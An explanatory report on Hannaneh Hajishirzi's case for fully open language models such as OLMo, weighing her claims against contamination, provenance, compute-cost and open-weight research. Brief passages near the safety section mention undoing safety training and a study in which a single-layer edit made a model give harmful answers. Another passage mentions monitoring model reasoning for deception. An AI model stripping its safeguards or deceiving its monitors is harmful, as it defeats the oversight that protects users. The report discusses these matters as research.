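# Hannaneh Hajishirzi's talks and interviews on open language models and academic AI research

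## Who is Hanna Hajishirzi, and where has she argued for open models?

Hannaneh (Hanna) Hajishirzi is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. She earned her doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and then, according to her university page, spent a postdoctoral year at Disney Research and Carnegie Mellon. She became a professor at the University of Washington in 2014, and in 2018 she also began working at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, according to a December 2024 profile in GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. At Ai2, she and Noah Smith, another Washington professor, ran the team behind OLMo, a family of language models, and Tülu, a collection of data and methods for refining such models after their main training.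 In March 2026 she joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team and kept her professorship.

Ai2 gives away almost everything that goes into these models, including the text they learn from. From 2023 on, Hajishirzi explained why to engineers, students, donors and reporters. Her argument depends on what a company withholds when it releases a model, so it helps to know how developers make one.

### How developers make a language model

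A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The first OLMo, from February 2024, is a good example because *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes every step. The paper lists 43 authors, with Hajishirzi last, where computer scientists usually put a senior researcher.

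The first stage is pre-training. The team began with Dolma, a text collection of about 2.7 trillion tokens. Roughly four-fifths came from web pages and most of the rest from computer code, with smaller shares from Reddit, scientific papers, old books and Wikipedia. Software filtered the text by language, quality and content and removed duplicates. The team then trained the model to predict each next token in the text. After every batch, an algorithm adjusted the weights to make the correct tokens a little more likely. The larger OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.46 trillion tokens in nearly 600,000 steps of about 4 million tokens each. The team tested it every thousand steps and kept hundreds of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model.

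Pre-training is the expensive part of building a language model. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2025), a newsletter for an online course, summarised a lecture in which the OpenAI researcher Yann Dubois said it takes more than 10 trillion tokens, months of work and over $10 million in computing.

A pre-trained model continues text but is not much good at answering questions or following instructions. Post-training teaches it to do both. For OLMo, the team used the Tülu recipe, which had two steps at the time. The model first trained on instructions paired with good responses, some from people and some from other models. It then trained on pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred over the other, using Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the preferred kind more probable. Developers of newer "reasoning" models add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model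 attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces the successful attempts. Dubois's figures for that stage were about a million problems, some weeks, and more than $1 million.

Each stage produces things that a developer can publish or keep private. Pre-training produces the text, the code that cleaned it, the order in which the model processed it, the training code and logs, the checkpoints and the finished weights. Post-training adds the instructions, the preference pairs, more code and a second set of weights. The developer can also publish the tests and exactly how it ran them. Groeneveld and colleagues released enough for an outsider to reconstruct the contents of every batch.

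### Closed, open-weight and fully open

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's interface. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, gave Anthropic's Claude as an example. (Nathan Lambert helped build OLMo, so he is no neutral party, but his definitions are the common ones.)

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but the developer keeps the training data and often the training code private. OpenAI released two such models under a permissive licence in August 2025, announcing them in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). The United Nations University observed in *OpenAI's Strategic Shift* that the code and data behind them remained proprietary.

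A fully open model comes with its weights, data, code, checkpoints and evaluations. Ai2's newest is Olmicro, a set of five small models for researchers with modest computing resources. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presented it on 30 November 2026. Lambert calls fully open models "open source", but others use the phrase for open weights alone, and much of the public dispute is about who gets to use it.

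Some releases do not fit neatly into these categories. In early 2024, Groeneveld and colleagues wrote that Mixtral came with weights and a brief report, the makers of MPT described the make-up of their dataset without releasing it, and Falcon's developers released part of theirs. Lambert's current example of an in-between case is Nvidia's Nemotron, for which the company releases much, but not all, of the data.

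OLMo was not the first fully open model either. The team's own paper credits two earlier projects, BLOOM and Pythia, with releasing their pre-training data and training code, and one Pythia model has 6.9 billion parameters, practically the same size as OLMo. This contradicts Ai2's launch announcement, which said that no open model of OLMo's scale came with both. OLMo's contribution was better performance. On eight tests of common-sense reasoning and similar skills, it averaged 69.3, against 63.0 for that Pythia model and 70.5 for Meta's open-weight Llama 2.

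### The talks, interviews and statements

Hajishirzi's earliest public statement on OLMo dates from May 2023, when Ai2 announced that it would build the model. Ai2 then planned for 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as the larger OLMo model had at launch. In the announcement, she said OLMo would be "the first language model specifically designed for scientific understanding and discovery". That claim is hard to reconcile with Pythia, which other researchers had released a month earlier as a suite for studying how models change with size.

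She gave two more prepared statements. In the February 2024 launch announcement, she compared research without training data to "studying the solar system without a telescope". In August 2025, GeekWire quoted her response to OpenAI's open-weight models, whose central sentence begins "At Ai2, we believe". Organisations often draft or polish such statements, so they are better evidence of what she was willing to endorse than of how she thinks aloud.

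The best source for that is an interview with Anabelle Nicoud, a staff writer at IBM, who spoke to Hajishirzi after a keynote at the PyTorch Conference in September 2024. The interview appeared in *Trustworthy AI* as questions and answers, and in it Hajishirzi talks at some length about training data, public understanding and trust. Nicoud is friendly and raises no objections; one of her questions reads, in full, "The training data often feels like a mystery, doesn't it?" The GeekWire profile draws on an interview and a follow-up email, but the reporter mostly paraphrases Hajishirzi on openness, and one of the more direct explanations of her motives comes from Smith.

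Her other appearances are documented mainly in other people's write-ups, usually the host's. The Allen School, her own department, reported her November 2023 luncheon keynote in *‘There’s so much great research here’* (2023). Nvidia, which helps fund her OMAI project to build open models for science, covered a panel at its GTC conference in March 2026. Briski's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* quotes two of her sentences from that panel, including a worry that progress was "getting limited into a few closed labs"; Noles (2026) gives the date and place. Megagon Labs' *EMNLP 2025 Highlights and Research Directions* summarizes her keynote at EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing, in four sentences without quotations.

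According to the Allen School, Hajishirzi told the luncheon, "All of these models are proprietary." Taken literally, that was wrong, because Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 four months earlier. She may well have meant the leading commercial products, and in the same report her team distinguishes several meanings of "open", but the quotation is too short to be sure. Hajishirzi (2024) likewise wrote in her abstract for the PyTorch keynote that the parameters of state-of-the-art models were not openly available. Meta had published the parameters of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 two months earlier.

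Authorship is another problem with the abstracts. Hajishirzi sent Columbia University an abstract (*OLMo*, 2024) for a talk on 23 October 2024, and the University of Pennsylvania printed the identical text for her lecture there the next day. The first three of its five sentences are the opening of the OLMo paper's abstract with a few words changed: "NLP research" became "AI research", "importance" became "significance", and "we believe" became "I argue that". Those three sentences make up 78 of the 145 words, by a simple count, and contain the entire argument for openness. The last sentence is more her own, since it closely follows the research aims on her university page.

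Hajishirzi reused the first two of those sentences in *How to build fully open language models*, written for a workshop on efficient language processing at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. She dropped the one with "I argue" and wrote about the cost of training instead. The PyTorch abstract starts differently, but that wording is also the team's. Smith's abstract for a December 2025 keynote opens with nearly the same sentence, according to JCDL's *Keynotes* (2025), the programme of a digital libraries conference. Hajishirzi is a senior author of the paper and may have written those lines herself, so the shared wording does not show that she borrowed her opinions. But the abstracts cannot be counted as separate occasions on which she worked out the case.

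Recordings are the better evidence for what she said. They exist for her fifteen-minute PyTorch keynote, *Open Language Models (OLMo)*; a Berkeley online lecture; her 2025 talk at an Apple workshop, *Opening Up the Full Language Model Pipeline*; and a Harvard seminar, for which she also supplied an abstract (Hajishirzi, 2026, *OLMo 3*).

| Date | Venue | Audience | Subject | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
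| 11 May 2023 | Ai2 announcement | Press, researchers | Plan to build OLMo | Prepared statement, Ai2 |
| 14 November 2023 | Allen School luncheon keynote, Seattle | Industry partners, alumni | Science of language models; OLMo, Dolma, Tülu | Host's report with quotations, Allen School |
| February 2024 | Ai2 announcement | Press, developers | Launch of OLMo | Prepared statement, Ai2 |
| 18 September 2024 | PyTorch Conference keynote, San Francisco | Machine-learning developers | OLMo, Dolma, Tülu | Recording, Hajishirzi; abstract |
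| Autumn 2024 | IBM website | Business readers | Openness, AI literacy, trust | Edited interview, Nicoud |
| 23 October 2024 | Columbia University | Computer scientists | OLMo and the case for access | Abstract, Hajishirzi |
| 24 October 2024 | University of Pennsylvania, Grace Hopper Distinguished Lecture | Computer scientists | Same as Columbia | Abstract, Hajishirzi |
| December 2024 | GeekWire profile | Seattle technology readers | Her career and working style | Edited interview and email, GeekWire |
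| 14 December 2024 | NeurIPS workshop keynote | Researchers on efficient models | Building open models at lower cost | Abstract, Hajishirzi |
| Spring 2025 | Berkeley online course | Online learners | Open training recipes for reasoning | Recording |
| 2025 | Apple workshop | Language researchers | The full OLMo and Tülu pipeline | Recording, Hajishirzi |
| August 2025 | Response to OpenAI's gpt-oss | Press | What counts as open | Prepared statement, GeekWire |
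| 2025 | EMNLP keynote | Language researchers | Open models and efficient training | Attendees' summary, Megagon Labs |
| 30 January 2026 | Kempner Institute seminar, Harvard | Researchers | Olmo 3 and its reasoning model | Recording and abstract, Hajishirzi |
| 18 March 2026 | Nvidia GTC panel, San Jose | Industry | Future of open models | Host's report with a quotation, Briski |

The list is probably incomplete. Her Harvard biography also mentions keynotes at the White House, at COLM (a conference on language modelling) and at a Linux event, but gives no dates or titles for them.

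In her abstracts up to October 2024, Hajishirzi mostly argues that researchers need access to models in order to study them. From that December, her titles shift to method, with "how to build", "recipes" and "pipeline" in them. By the Harvard seminar, she was citing another benefit of full release, "infinite customization", meaning that a user can step in and change a model at any stage of its development. She doesn't mention biases or risks in that abstract, though they had been part of her stated reason for openness fifteen months earlier.

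## Why does she say that open weights are not enough?

Hajishirzi made most of this argument in her luncheon keynote of November 2023. She said the leading models are proprietary, so it is "very hard for AI researchers to actually understand and analyze what is going on". The Allen School report paraphrases her next point, that researchers still cannot see the training data when a company opens an interface to its model or lets them use the model itself. So researchers need the whole pipeline, from the training text to the evaluations. She said "there are too many question marks" about the closed models, and outsiders did not even know how many tokens those models were trained on.

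Her claim about weights is the disputed step in the argument. Researchers who have a model's weights can run it, alter it and look inside it far more freely than they can with a closed model. Hajishirzi argues that the weights are the result of training, and that nobody can explain them without seeing what went into the training. She put this most strongly at OLMo's launch in February 2024, when she said that without training data researchers "cannot scientifically understand how a model is working", in a statement quoted in *AI2's OLMo 7B Is a "Truly Open Source" Large Language Model*. Alongside the telescope, she offered a second comparison, "drug discovery without clinical trials". It fits poorly because a clinical trial tests a finished drug, and anyone can test a finished model without its training data.

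Hajishirzi's abstracts make a weaker claim that is much easier to defend: some questions can't be answered without the information that companies withhold. Her NeurIPS keynote abstract lists training data, architectures and development among the undisclosed details. Her Pennsylvania abstract adds that these details matter for studying the models, "including their biases and potential risks".

She gives her fullest reasons in the IBM interview. She told Nicoud that when the OLMo project started, the team "questioned the validity of numbers reported by some companies" and wanted to rule out scores from hand-picked tests. She also worried about the public, to whom the models feel "like magic". Developers could explain that a model gives a certain answer because of certain patterns in its training data, and she thought demos of this would be "really impactful". She hoped this would build trust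 among people who believe that language models simply make things up. Checkpoints would also let researchers watch knowledge develop during training. Outsiders have since tried most of this on Ai2's models, with mixed results.

### Were the test questions in the training data?

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If those questions were in the training text, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. With an open-weight model, outsiders mostly depend on the developer to disclose this. For example, Groeneveld and colleagues note that Meta reported finding questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, in Llama 2's pre-training data.

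Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, could search Olmo 3's training data themselves for duplicates of benchmark questions. They took all the data used to post-train the Instruct model and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. Software turned each passage, and each question from four benchmarks, into an embedding, a list of numbers that places text with similar content close together. For two programming benchmarks, a language model then judged whether the closest matches posed the same problem as the test question. The researchers checked the model's judgments against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand and found that it rarely flagged false duplicates but missed a fair number of real ones.

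At least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores, appeared word for word in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. The team has since fixed this. Reworded duplicates were even more common. The search found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the CodeForces problems, which come from programming contests. Of the standard filters, the best single method removed only 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

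To see whether such duplicates matter, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. When they used the lower rate of duplicates they estimated for real training data, the model beat a clean version, trained without the duplicates, by 11.4 points on questions it had not seen in any form. Part of that gap arose because the clean version's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% late in training. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models beat their clean versions by 9.9 and 11.4 points.

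This is the best evidence for Hajishirzi's position, and it is awkward for Ai2, since the contaminated data was its own. Publishing everything did not prevent the mistake, but it let outsiders find it. Spiesberger and colleagues write that they could do so only because of the Olmo team's unusual transparency. Nobody can run the same search on other models, and they add that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is more contaminated than those models.

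Still, Hajishirzi overstated the benefit when she told IBM that transparency "makes clear what is in the data." The Olmo team had the data all along, and its filters missed half a test set. Even the partial search took two days on eight high-end GPUs. The Qwen results also narrow the claim a little. Alibaba keeps Qwen's training data private, but researchers could still use the weights to measure what contamination would do to a score. They needed the data to search for contamination that had already happened.

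### Where did an answer come from?

About half a year after the IBM interview, Ai2 released a demo of roughly the kind Hajishirzi had asked for. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, describes a system that finds the parts of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the training data.

The team indexed every position in the training text in advance, sorting the positions alphabetically by the words that follow, so that finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. For each starting point in the answer, the system finds the longest match, then discards any match that sits inside a longer one. It keeps the matches made up of the rarest words, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation. The index covers 4.6 trillion tokens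 in 3.2 billion documents, and in a test on 98 conversations a search took about four and a half seconds.

In one example, a user can click on OLMo's statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair and open a web page that contains those words. In another, OLMo solves a math competition problem, and the system finds one line of its working, the calculation of a binomial coefficient, in the post-training data. The second example is more interesting because it suggests the model may have repeated a step that looks like reasoning from its training data.

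A match only suggests that the model learned the phrase from that document, though. The paper's limitations section says readers should not take the matching documents as having "a causal effect" on the output, or as evidence that the output is true. The model may have learned the phrase from many other pages, or from a paraphrase that exact matching cannot find. Other methods estimate how much each training example changed a given answer, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues consider them unworkable on trillions of tokens.

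Exact matching also breaks easily. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name splits a long match into short pieces that appear in many places.

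So researchers still mostly can't show that a model answers as it does because of patterns in its data, as in Hajishirzi's example. She partly conceded this to Nicoud, saying that connecting particular decisions to data in a way the public can follow is "challenging" and that, on explaining models well enough to earn public trust, "we're not there yet". Ai2 was less careful when it announced Olmo 3 a year later. It told users of the reasoning model that they could "trace those behaviors back to the data and training decisions that produced them", which is more than the OLMoTrace paper supports.

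### When does a skill appear?

In 2021, before OLMo existed, Hajishirzi co-wrote *Probing Across Time*, a study of what the language model RoBERTa knew at different points in its training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of the same kind, cites it as a forerunner.

They tested models from four families, including OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, on 91 small tasks, using about 20 checkpoints from each model's first trillion training tokens. Some tasks were simple, such as putting a word in capitals or turning "run" into "running". Others chained simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers counted a skill as learned once accuracy passed a fixed threshold, then compared the order in which the models learned the skills.

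The models learned the skills in much the same order, starting with copying, then changes of case, then word forms, then translation and harder problems. Agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.81, where 1 means identical order. In 54 of 76 cases, a skill that chained others together appeared no earlier than the skills it combined. But agreement dropped substantially when the researchers instead counted a skill as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score.

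Checkpoints mattered more to this study than the training text. The published data still helped, because the order held for both a model trained mostly on code and one trained mostly on ordinary prose.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined how models pick up a labelling task from examples in the prompt. OLMo 2 models could copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoint tested. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to choose a label by the type of item at some point before 630 billion tokens of training, and the 1-billion-parameter model never did. The researchers also tried a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, but it did no better than chance at any checkpoint, so it couldn't show the order in which these abilities develop. Hajishirzi's Pennsylvania abstract asks for "powerful, truly open" models, and the Pythia result is a good reason to include "powerful", because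 researchers can't study how a model learns a task if it never learns it, however open the model is.

### What she asked of OpenAI

In a statement in GeekWire, Hajishirzi welcomed the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, the company's first since GPT-2. She was "excited to see OpenAI has joined the efforts", though she put "open source" in quotation marks. She thought progress required open weights, open data, transparent training methods, checkpoints from pre-training and the stage just after it, and shared evaluations.

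OpenAI had met the first demand and part of the third. It published the weights and many details of the architecture, including the number of layers and how the model activates only some of its parameters for each token. It did not release the training data, saying only that the data focused on science and technology subjects, coding and general knowledge. GeekWire's account of the release mentions no intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI also promised to publish an evaluation set based on the results of a $500,000 contest to find safety flaws.

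OpenAI also said it had avoided directly training the model's written reasoning, so that researchers could monitor that reasoning for signs of misuse or deception. This was not on Hajishirzi's list, but it helps safety researchers and doesn't require access to the training data. She did not discuss it in her published statement. She called for "deeper, more verifiable standards of openness" and gave reasons beyond science, including public trust and "global competitiveness".

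She did not say why a company would agree to her terms. Ali Farhadi, who was running Ai2, had spoken more frankly a few months earlier in the Associated Press interview *AI nonprofit CEO says ‘closed nature’ of most artificial intelligence research hinders innovation* (2025). He guessed that some training data contains "a little bit of questionable material" and that companies regard the data as their most valuable property. He thought they were right about its value. If so, better arguments about science are unlikely to persuade them.

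That November, Olmo 3 came with what Ai2 calls a "model flow", meaning "every stage, checkpoint, dataset, and dependency required to create and modify it". Most of those items were already on the August list, but the argument for releasing them had shifted from inspecting a model to customizing it. According to Ai2's post, someone who needs a model to know a specialist field may have to add that knowledge at an earlier stage of development, where the final weights are no help. Ai2 gave its own example in December, when it resumed Olmo 3's reinforcement learning for three more weeks and gained over five points on a mathematics test. The extra run used 224 GPUs, so few outsiders could have done the same.

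The team shares the phrase. Smith (2025), in *Model Flows*, used it for a keynote in December, and Hajishirzi put it in the title of her Harvard seminar the following month.

### How far researchers get with weights alone

Outsiders do a lot with open-weight models, which counts against Hajishirzi's strong claim. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers that mention one of eight open-weight model families and found 258 that needed the weights. Their study, *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts these papers by what the researchers did, and many fall into more than one category.

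| Use of the weights | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training for a task or field) | 67% |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% |
| Compressing the model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continued pre-training | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

Researchers can do much more with open-weight models than with closed ones. In a comparison group of papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing except write prompts and study the answers. The 258 papers include work that reverse-engineered how parts of a model arrive at a prediction, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can "scientifically understand" a model without its data. Other researchers added specialist knowledge to Llama 2 by continuing its pre-training on medical texts, without access to anything like a model flow.

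None of the eight model families had open pre-training data, so any paper that depended on such data would have used another model. The study is therefore strong evidence that open weights are useful, but it doesn't show how much research needs the data. Miller and colleagues make the same point, and name OLMo and BLOOM as models that allow a deeper look at how training data shapes behaviour and bias.

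Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), published after Hajishirzi had left for Microsoft, gives examples of that deeper look. Besides the contamination study, it lists outside research that used Olmo models to study demographic bias in medical uses, whether models' stated knowledge cutoffs are accurate, and how models reason about drug names. Ai2 says that a fully open model was "essential" in every case. That is plausible for work that searches the training data, but the list is short and Ai2 chose the examples.

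In her abstracts, Hajishirzi objects that the most powerful models are closed and offers a different model to study. She doesn't address the harder problem of showing that what researchers learn about OLMo also holds for the systems people actually use. It is encouraging that models from four families, trained on different data, acquired skills in a consistent order. But those models had at most 13 billion parameters, and all were open enough to have published checkpoints. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that models with public training data are few and may not be typical.

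### Models that nobody can recall

The main objection to all this is about safety. A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things. Users can also undo the safety training, and with OLMo they don't need to, because Ai2 published versions of the first 7-billion-parameter model from before and after post-training. When Groeneveld and colleagues tested them with ToxiGen, a set of prompts that invite hateful text, the earlier version produced toxic text 81.4% of the time and the later one 1.7%.

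Hajishirzi and her co-authors answer the objection in the OLMo paper's ethics statement. They concede that people may use the models "in unintended ways that cause harm", but reply that openness also speeds up research on preventing harm. They add that comparable models were already available under permissive licences, so a stricter licence for OLMo "would not remove the overall risk in the field". Dirk Groeneveld, the paper's first author, similarly told a reporter that misuse is possible but that the benefits outweigh it (*Ai2 releases new language models competitive with Meta's Llama*, 2024).

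The point about comparable models was reasonable for OLMo in 2024, when anyone could download the slightly stronger Llama 2. But it is a poor general rule, because every developer can use the last release to excuse the next one. It also fails for any open model that can do something dangerous that earlier ones could not.

Ai2's unsigned post *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) makes the fullest case for why research on preventing harm needs more than open weights. Ai2 argues that fixes to closed models are "band-aids" because they patch one behaviour at a time without anyone knowing what the model has learned or from where. It supported this argument with tools, including a public set of 262,000 examples for training models to resist attempts to get round their safeguards. The post doesn't mention recall. Some of the best support for its view comes from work with weights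 alone. The Georgetown study describes researchers in Singapore who found the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that matter most for safety and edited them so that the models would resist attacks on their safeguards. It also describes a team that found a small edit to one layer could instead make a model give harmful answers.

Lambert told his Harvard class in October 2026 that AI needs more openness "to foster safety". He also put the question "Are open technology platforms controllable?" on one of his first slides.

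Full release also carries a risk. The OLMoTrace paper warns that the tool could make it easier to find private information, copyrighted text and toxic material in the training data, which open weights alone do not expose in this way.

Hajishirzi co-authored these two papers, but she does not answer the misuse objection herself in her abstracts, press statements or IBM interview, and Nicoud did not ask her to. She comes closest in the Pennsylvania abstract, which presents "biases and potential risks" as something that open models help scientists study. That may well be true, but it doesn't address what anyone should do about a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

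## What does she say about the compute gap, and do the numbers bear her out?

Hajishirzi told her luncheon audience in November 2023 that OLMo "still requires a lot of GPUs and compute". According to the Allen School, she called for more efficient methods so that more communities could use such models, and she hoped the project would narrow the gap between public and private research. The day ended with a prize for QLoRA, a student method that makes fine-tuning more efficient by storing a model's weights at lower precision and training only a small set of added ones. It cuts the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, so one professional GPU is enough. However, it does not reduce the compute needed for pre-training.

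Hajishirzi gives no figures for university budgets or hardware in her abstracts and press interviews, and she complains more about what companies keep secret than about what they can afford. In late 2024 she described the gap mainly as one of know-how. "The big companies have figured it out," she said of post-training in Tech Brew's *AI2's new release aims to close the gap* (2024), while the open-source community had not, "because it's a big effort". The work requires separate teams to evaluate the model, collect data and build the infrastructure. Ai2 can close part of the gap by publishing what it knows, but its readers still need GPUs.

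### What one training run takes

A common rule of thumb puts the computing for pre-training at 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and training does about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The first OLMo had 7 billion parameters, and Groeneveld and colleagues trained it on 2.46 trillion tokens:

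6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.46 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²³ operations

An H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, can do just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job gets about 40% of that. A group with eight H100s would therefore need about a year. The OLMo team had up to 1,024 AMD GPUs on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland and 216 Nvidia GPUs from the company MosaicML.

Eight H100s would need about 11 years to complete the main stage of pre-training for Olmo 3 32B. The model's technical report, which Hajishirzi co-wrote, gives 5.5 trillion tokens for that stage and a speed of 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU. The team had planned for 5.9 trillion tokens but stopped early. The real run was slower than that speed implies, partly because of crashes, and at its actual pace eight GPUs would have taken about 14 years.

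The team had a cluster of 1,024 H100s and finished in 56 days, including post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. The figure leaves out the experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe. It also leaves out the three extra weeks of reinforcement learning behind Olmo 3.1 Think, which would add about $226,000 at the same price.

### What academics have

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Even if all four were H100s, which is generous, training Olmo 3 32B on them would take more than 20 years.

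*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) asked language researchers in universities and companies how many GPUs they could use, and 229 answered. About 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people, each with more than 100, accounted for about 86% of all the GPUs in the survey.

Universities do have larger shared clusters. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a National Science Foundation workshop, puts a typical one at a few hundred data-centre GPUs and notes that researchers often face significant delays in using them. A university could pre-train Olmo 3 32B on 256 H100s in about five months, but nobody else could use those GPUs during that time.

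Hajishirzi is right that companies now build most large models. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) analysed 650 notable models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Among the quarter that used the most computing for their time, the share produced by academic labs fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. Allen and Taufer report that in 2024 industry produced nearly 90% of notable models, and the research group Epoch AI found none from academia.

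Besiroglu and colleagues point to staffing as well as money, since running a large cluster takes dedicated engineers and a doctoral student usually works alone or in a small team. They add that academic research is more varied and often doesn't need much computing, so some of the decline may reflect what academics want to study.

Universities also differ widely from one another, which Hajishirzi's contrast between public and private does not show. Allen and Taufer compared computing research spending at 146 leading research universities. The median was $6.1 million a year in states that qualify for a federal programme to build up research capacity, and $14.9 million elsewhere. The $2.75 million for Olmo 3 32B would be 45% of the first median and 18% of the second. National computing schemes help, but researchers at the leading universities used roughly three-quarters of the time on them from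 2014 to 2023.

### Training for less

Hajishirzi's answer to the compute gap is to get more out of each GPU and publish how. "We optimize for quality vs. compute cost," she wrote in her NeurIPS abstract. GeekWire reported that Ai2 makes up for its smaller resources partly by training more efficiently, and that she and the team take pride in matching larger rivals. Smith said that during work on Tülu 3 she rallied the team around beating one competitor, which he would identify only as "X".

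OLMoE, from September 2024, is the clearest example of reduced training compute. In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture of experts divides much of each layer into smaller networks, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for any one token, and only those count in the formula. Training it on 5 trillion tokens therefore took about 3 × 10²² operations, less than a third of what the first OLMo needed for half as much text. The reduction doesn't extend to memory, because the computer must still hold all 7 billion parameters.

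Hajishirzi told Nicoud that a mixture of experts gives higher accuracy than a dense model for "the same training effort". She said the good results were unsurprising because frontier models already used the method. So OLMoE reduced the compute needed to train a small model, but it gave Ai2 no advantage over the companies.

The other claims compare Ai2's models with open-weight models of about the same size. *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) reports that Ai2's model took a third as much compute to train as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B "while reaching similar performance". The two models are the same size, so by the formula the difference comes from training on a third as much text.

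Ai2's description of the two models as "similar" was generous, especially for coding. The Olmo team later ran both base models, the versions before post-training, through the broader set of tests it built for Olmo 3. OLMo 2 32B trailed in four of the five groups and scored less than half as much on coding, 20.5 against 48.3. It led only on questions that call for a written answer. Ai2 had not yet built the broader set when it made the claim.

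The claim for Olmo 3 is better supported. In her Harvard abstract, Hajishirzi said that Olmo 3 Think was "narrowing the gap" to Qwen 3 32B after training on a sixth as many tokens. In the technical report, the later 3.1 version beats Qwen 3 on 7 of 16 tests. It is well ahead on following precise instructions and on one set of competition mathematics problems, but well behind on graduate-level science questions, where it scores 57.5 to Qwen 3's 67.3. However, these results come from the team's own tests, against rivals it chose.

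A comparison between two Ai2 models is better evidence for her approach. Olmo 3 32B is the same size as OLMo 2 32B and was trained on slightly less text, but its base model scored 39.7 on coding, up from 20.5, and 61.9 on mathematics, up from 53.9. Multiple-choice scores barely moved. The team also held back four tests until after the release, so it could not have tuned the model to them. Olmo 3 scored higher than OLMo 2 on all four, but below Qwen 2.5 32B. Better data and methods clearly improved performance a lot without more pre-training, but mostly in the skills the team was targeting.

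The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* relayed a different kind of efficiency claim from Ai2, that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained 2.5 times as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in GPU-hours per token. This figure measures how fast the hardware processes text, not how much the model learns from it.

None of this closes the gap with the largest developers. Allen and Taufer estimate that the training compute of notable models doubles roughly every five months. At that rate, a sixfold saving offsets about 13 months of growth. Companies can also read Ai2's papers and apply the same savings to much larger budgets. Hajishirzi doesn't seem to mind, since she told GeekWire that the team wanted to "inform many other researchers and companies about what new models should look like".

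### The Tülu 3 recipe

Sharing recipes helps most in post-training, which costs much less than pre-training. In a November 2024 briefing that GeekWire covered, Ai2 presented Tülu 3 as a way for others to do post-training well without the computing power needed to train a new model from scratch. Hajishirzi explained the recipe to an online Berkeley class the following spring.

In *Accelerating the Science of Open Language Models*, her slides for a Washington class on the same material, Hajishirzi tells developers to start their preparation by choosing the skills they want a model to have and finding good tests for them. They then collect typical requests, check the licences on the data and remove any test questions from it.

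The first training step uses supervised examples, which for reasoning problems have to include the working. If shirts cost $25 and every third one is free, the example has to show why seven shirts cost $125. Having people write such solutions is slow and expensive, so the team used language models. To keep the problems varied, it started with about 250,000 short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a chemistry researcher, and asked for problems to suit each one. This gave about 150,000 hard mathematics problems, 50,000 easier ones and 35,000 programming tasks. GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet then wrote the solutions. For the mathematics, the team generated several solutions to each problem and dropped the problem if no answer won a majority. Training on the remaining 60% or so of the data worked as well as training on the full set for hard problems, and better for easy ones.

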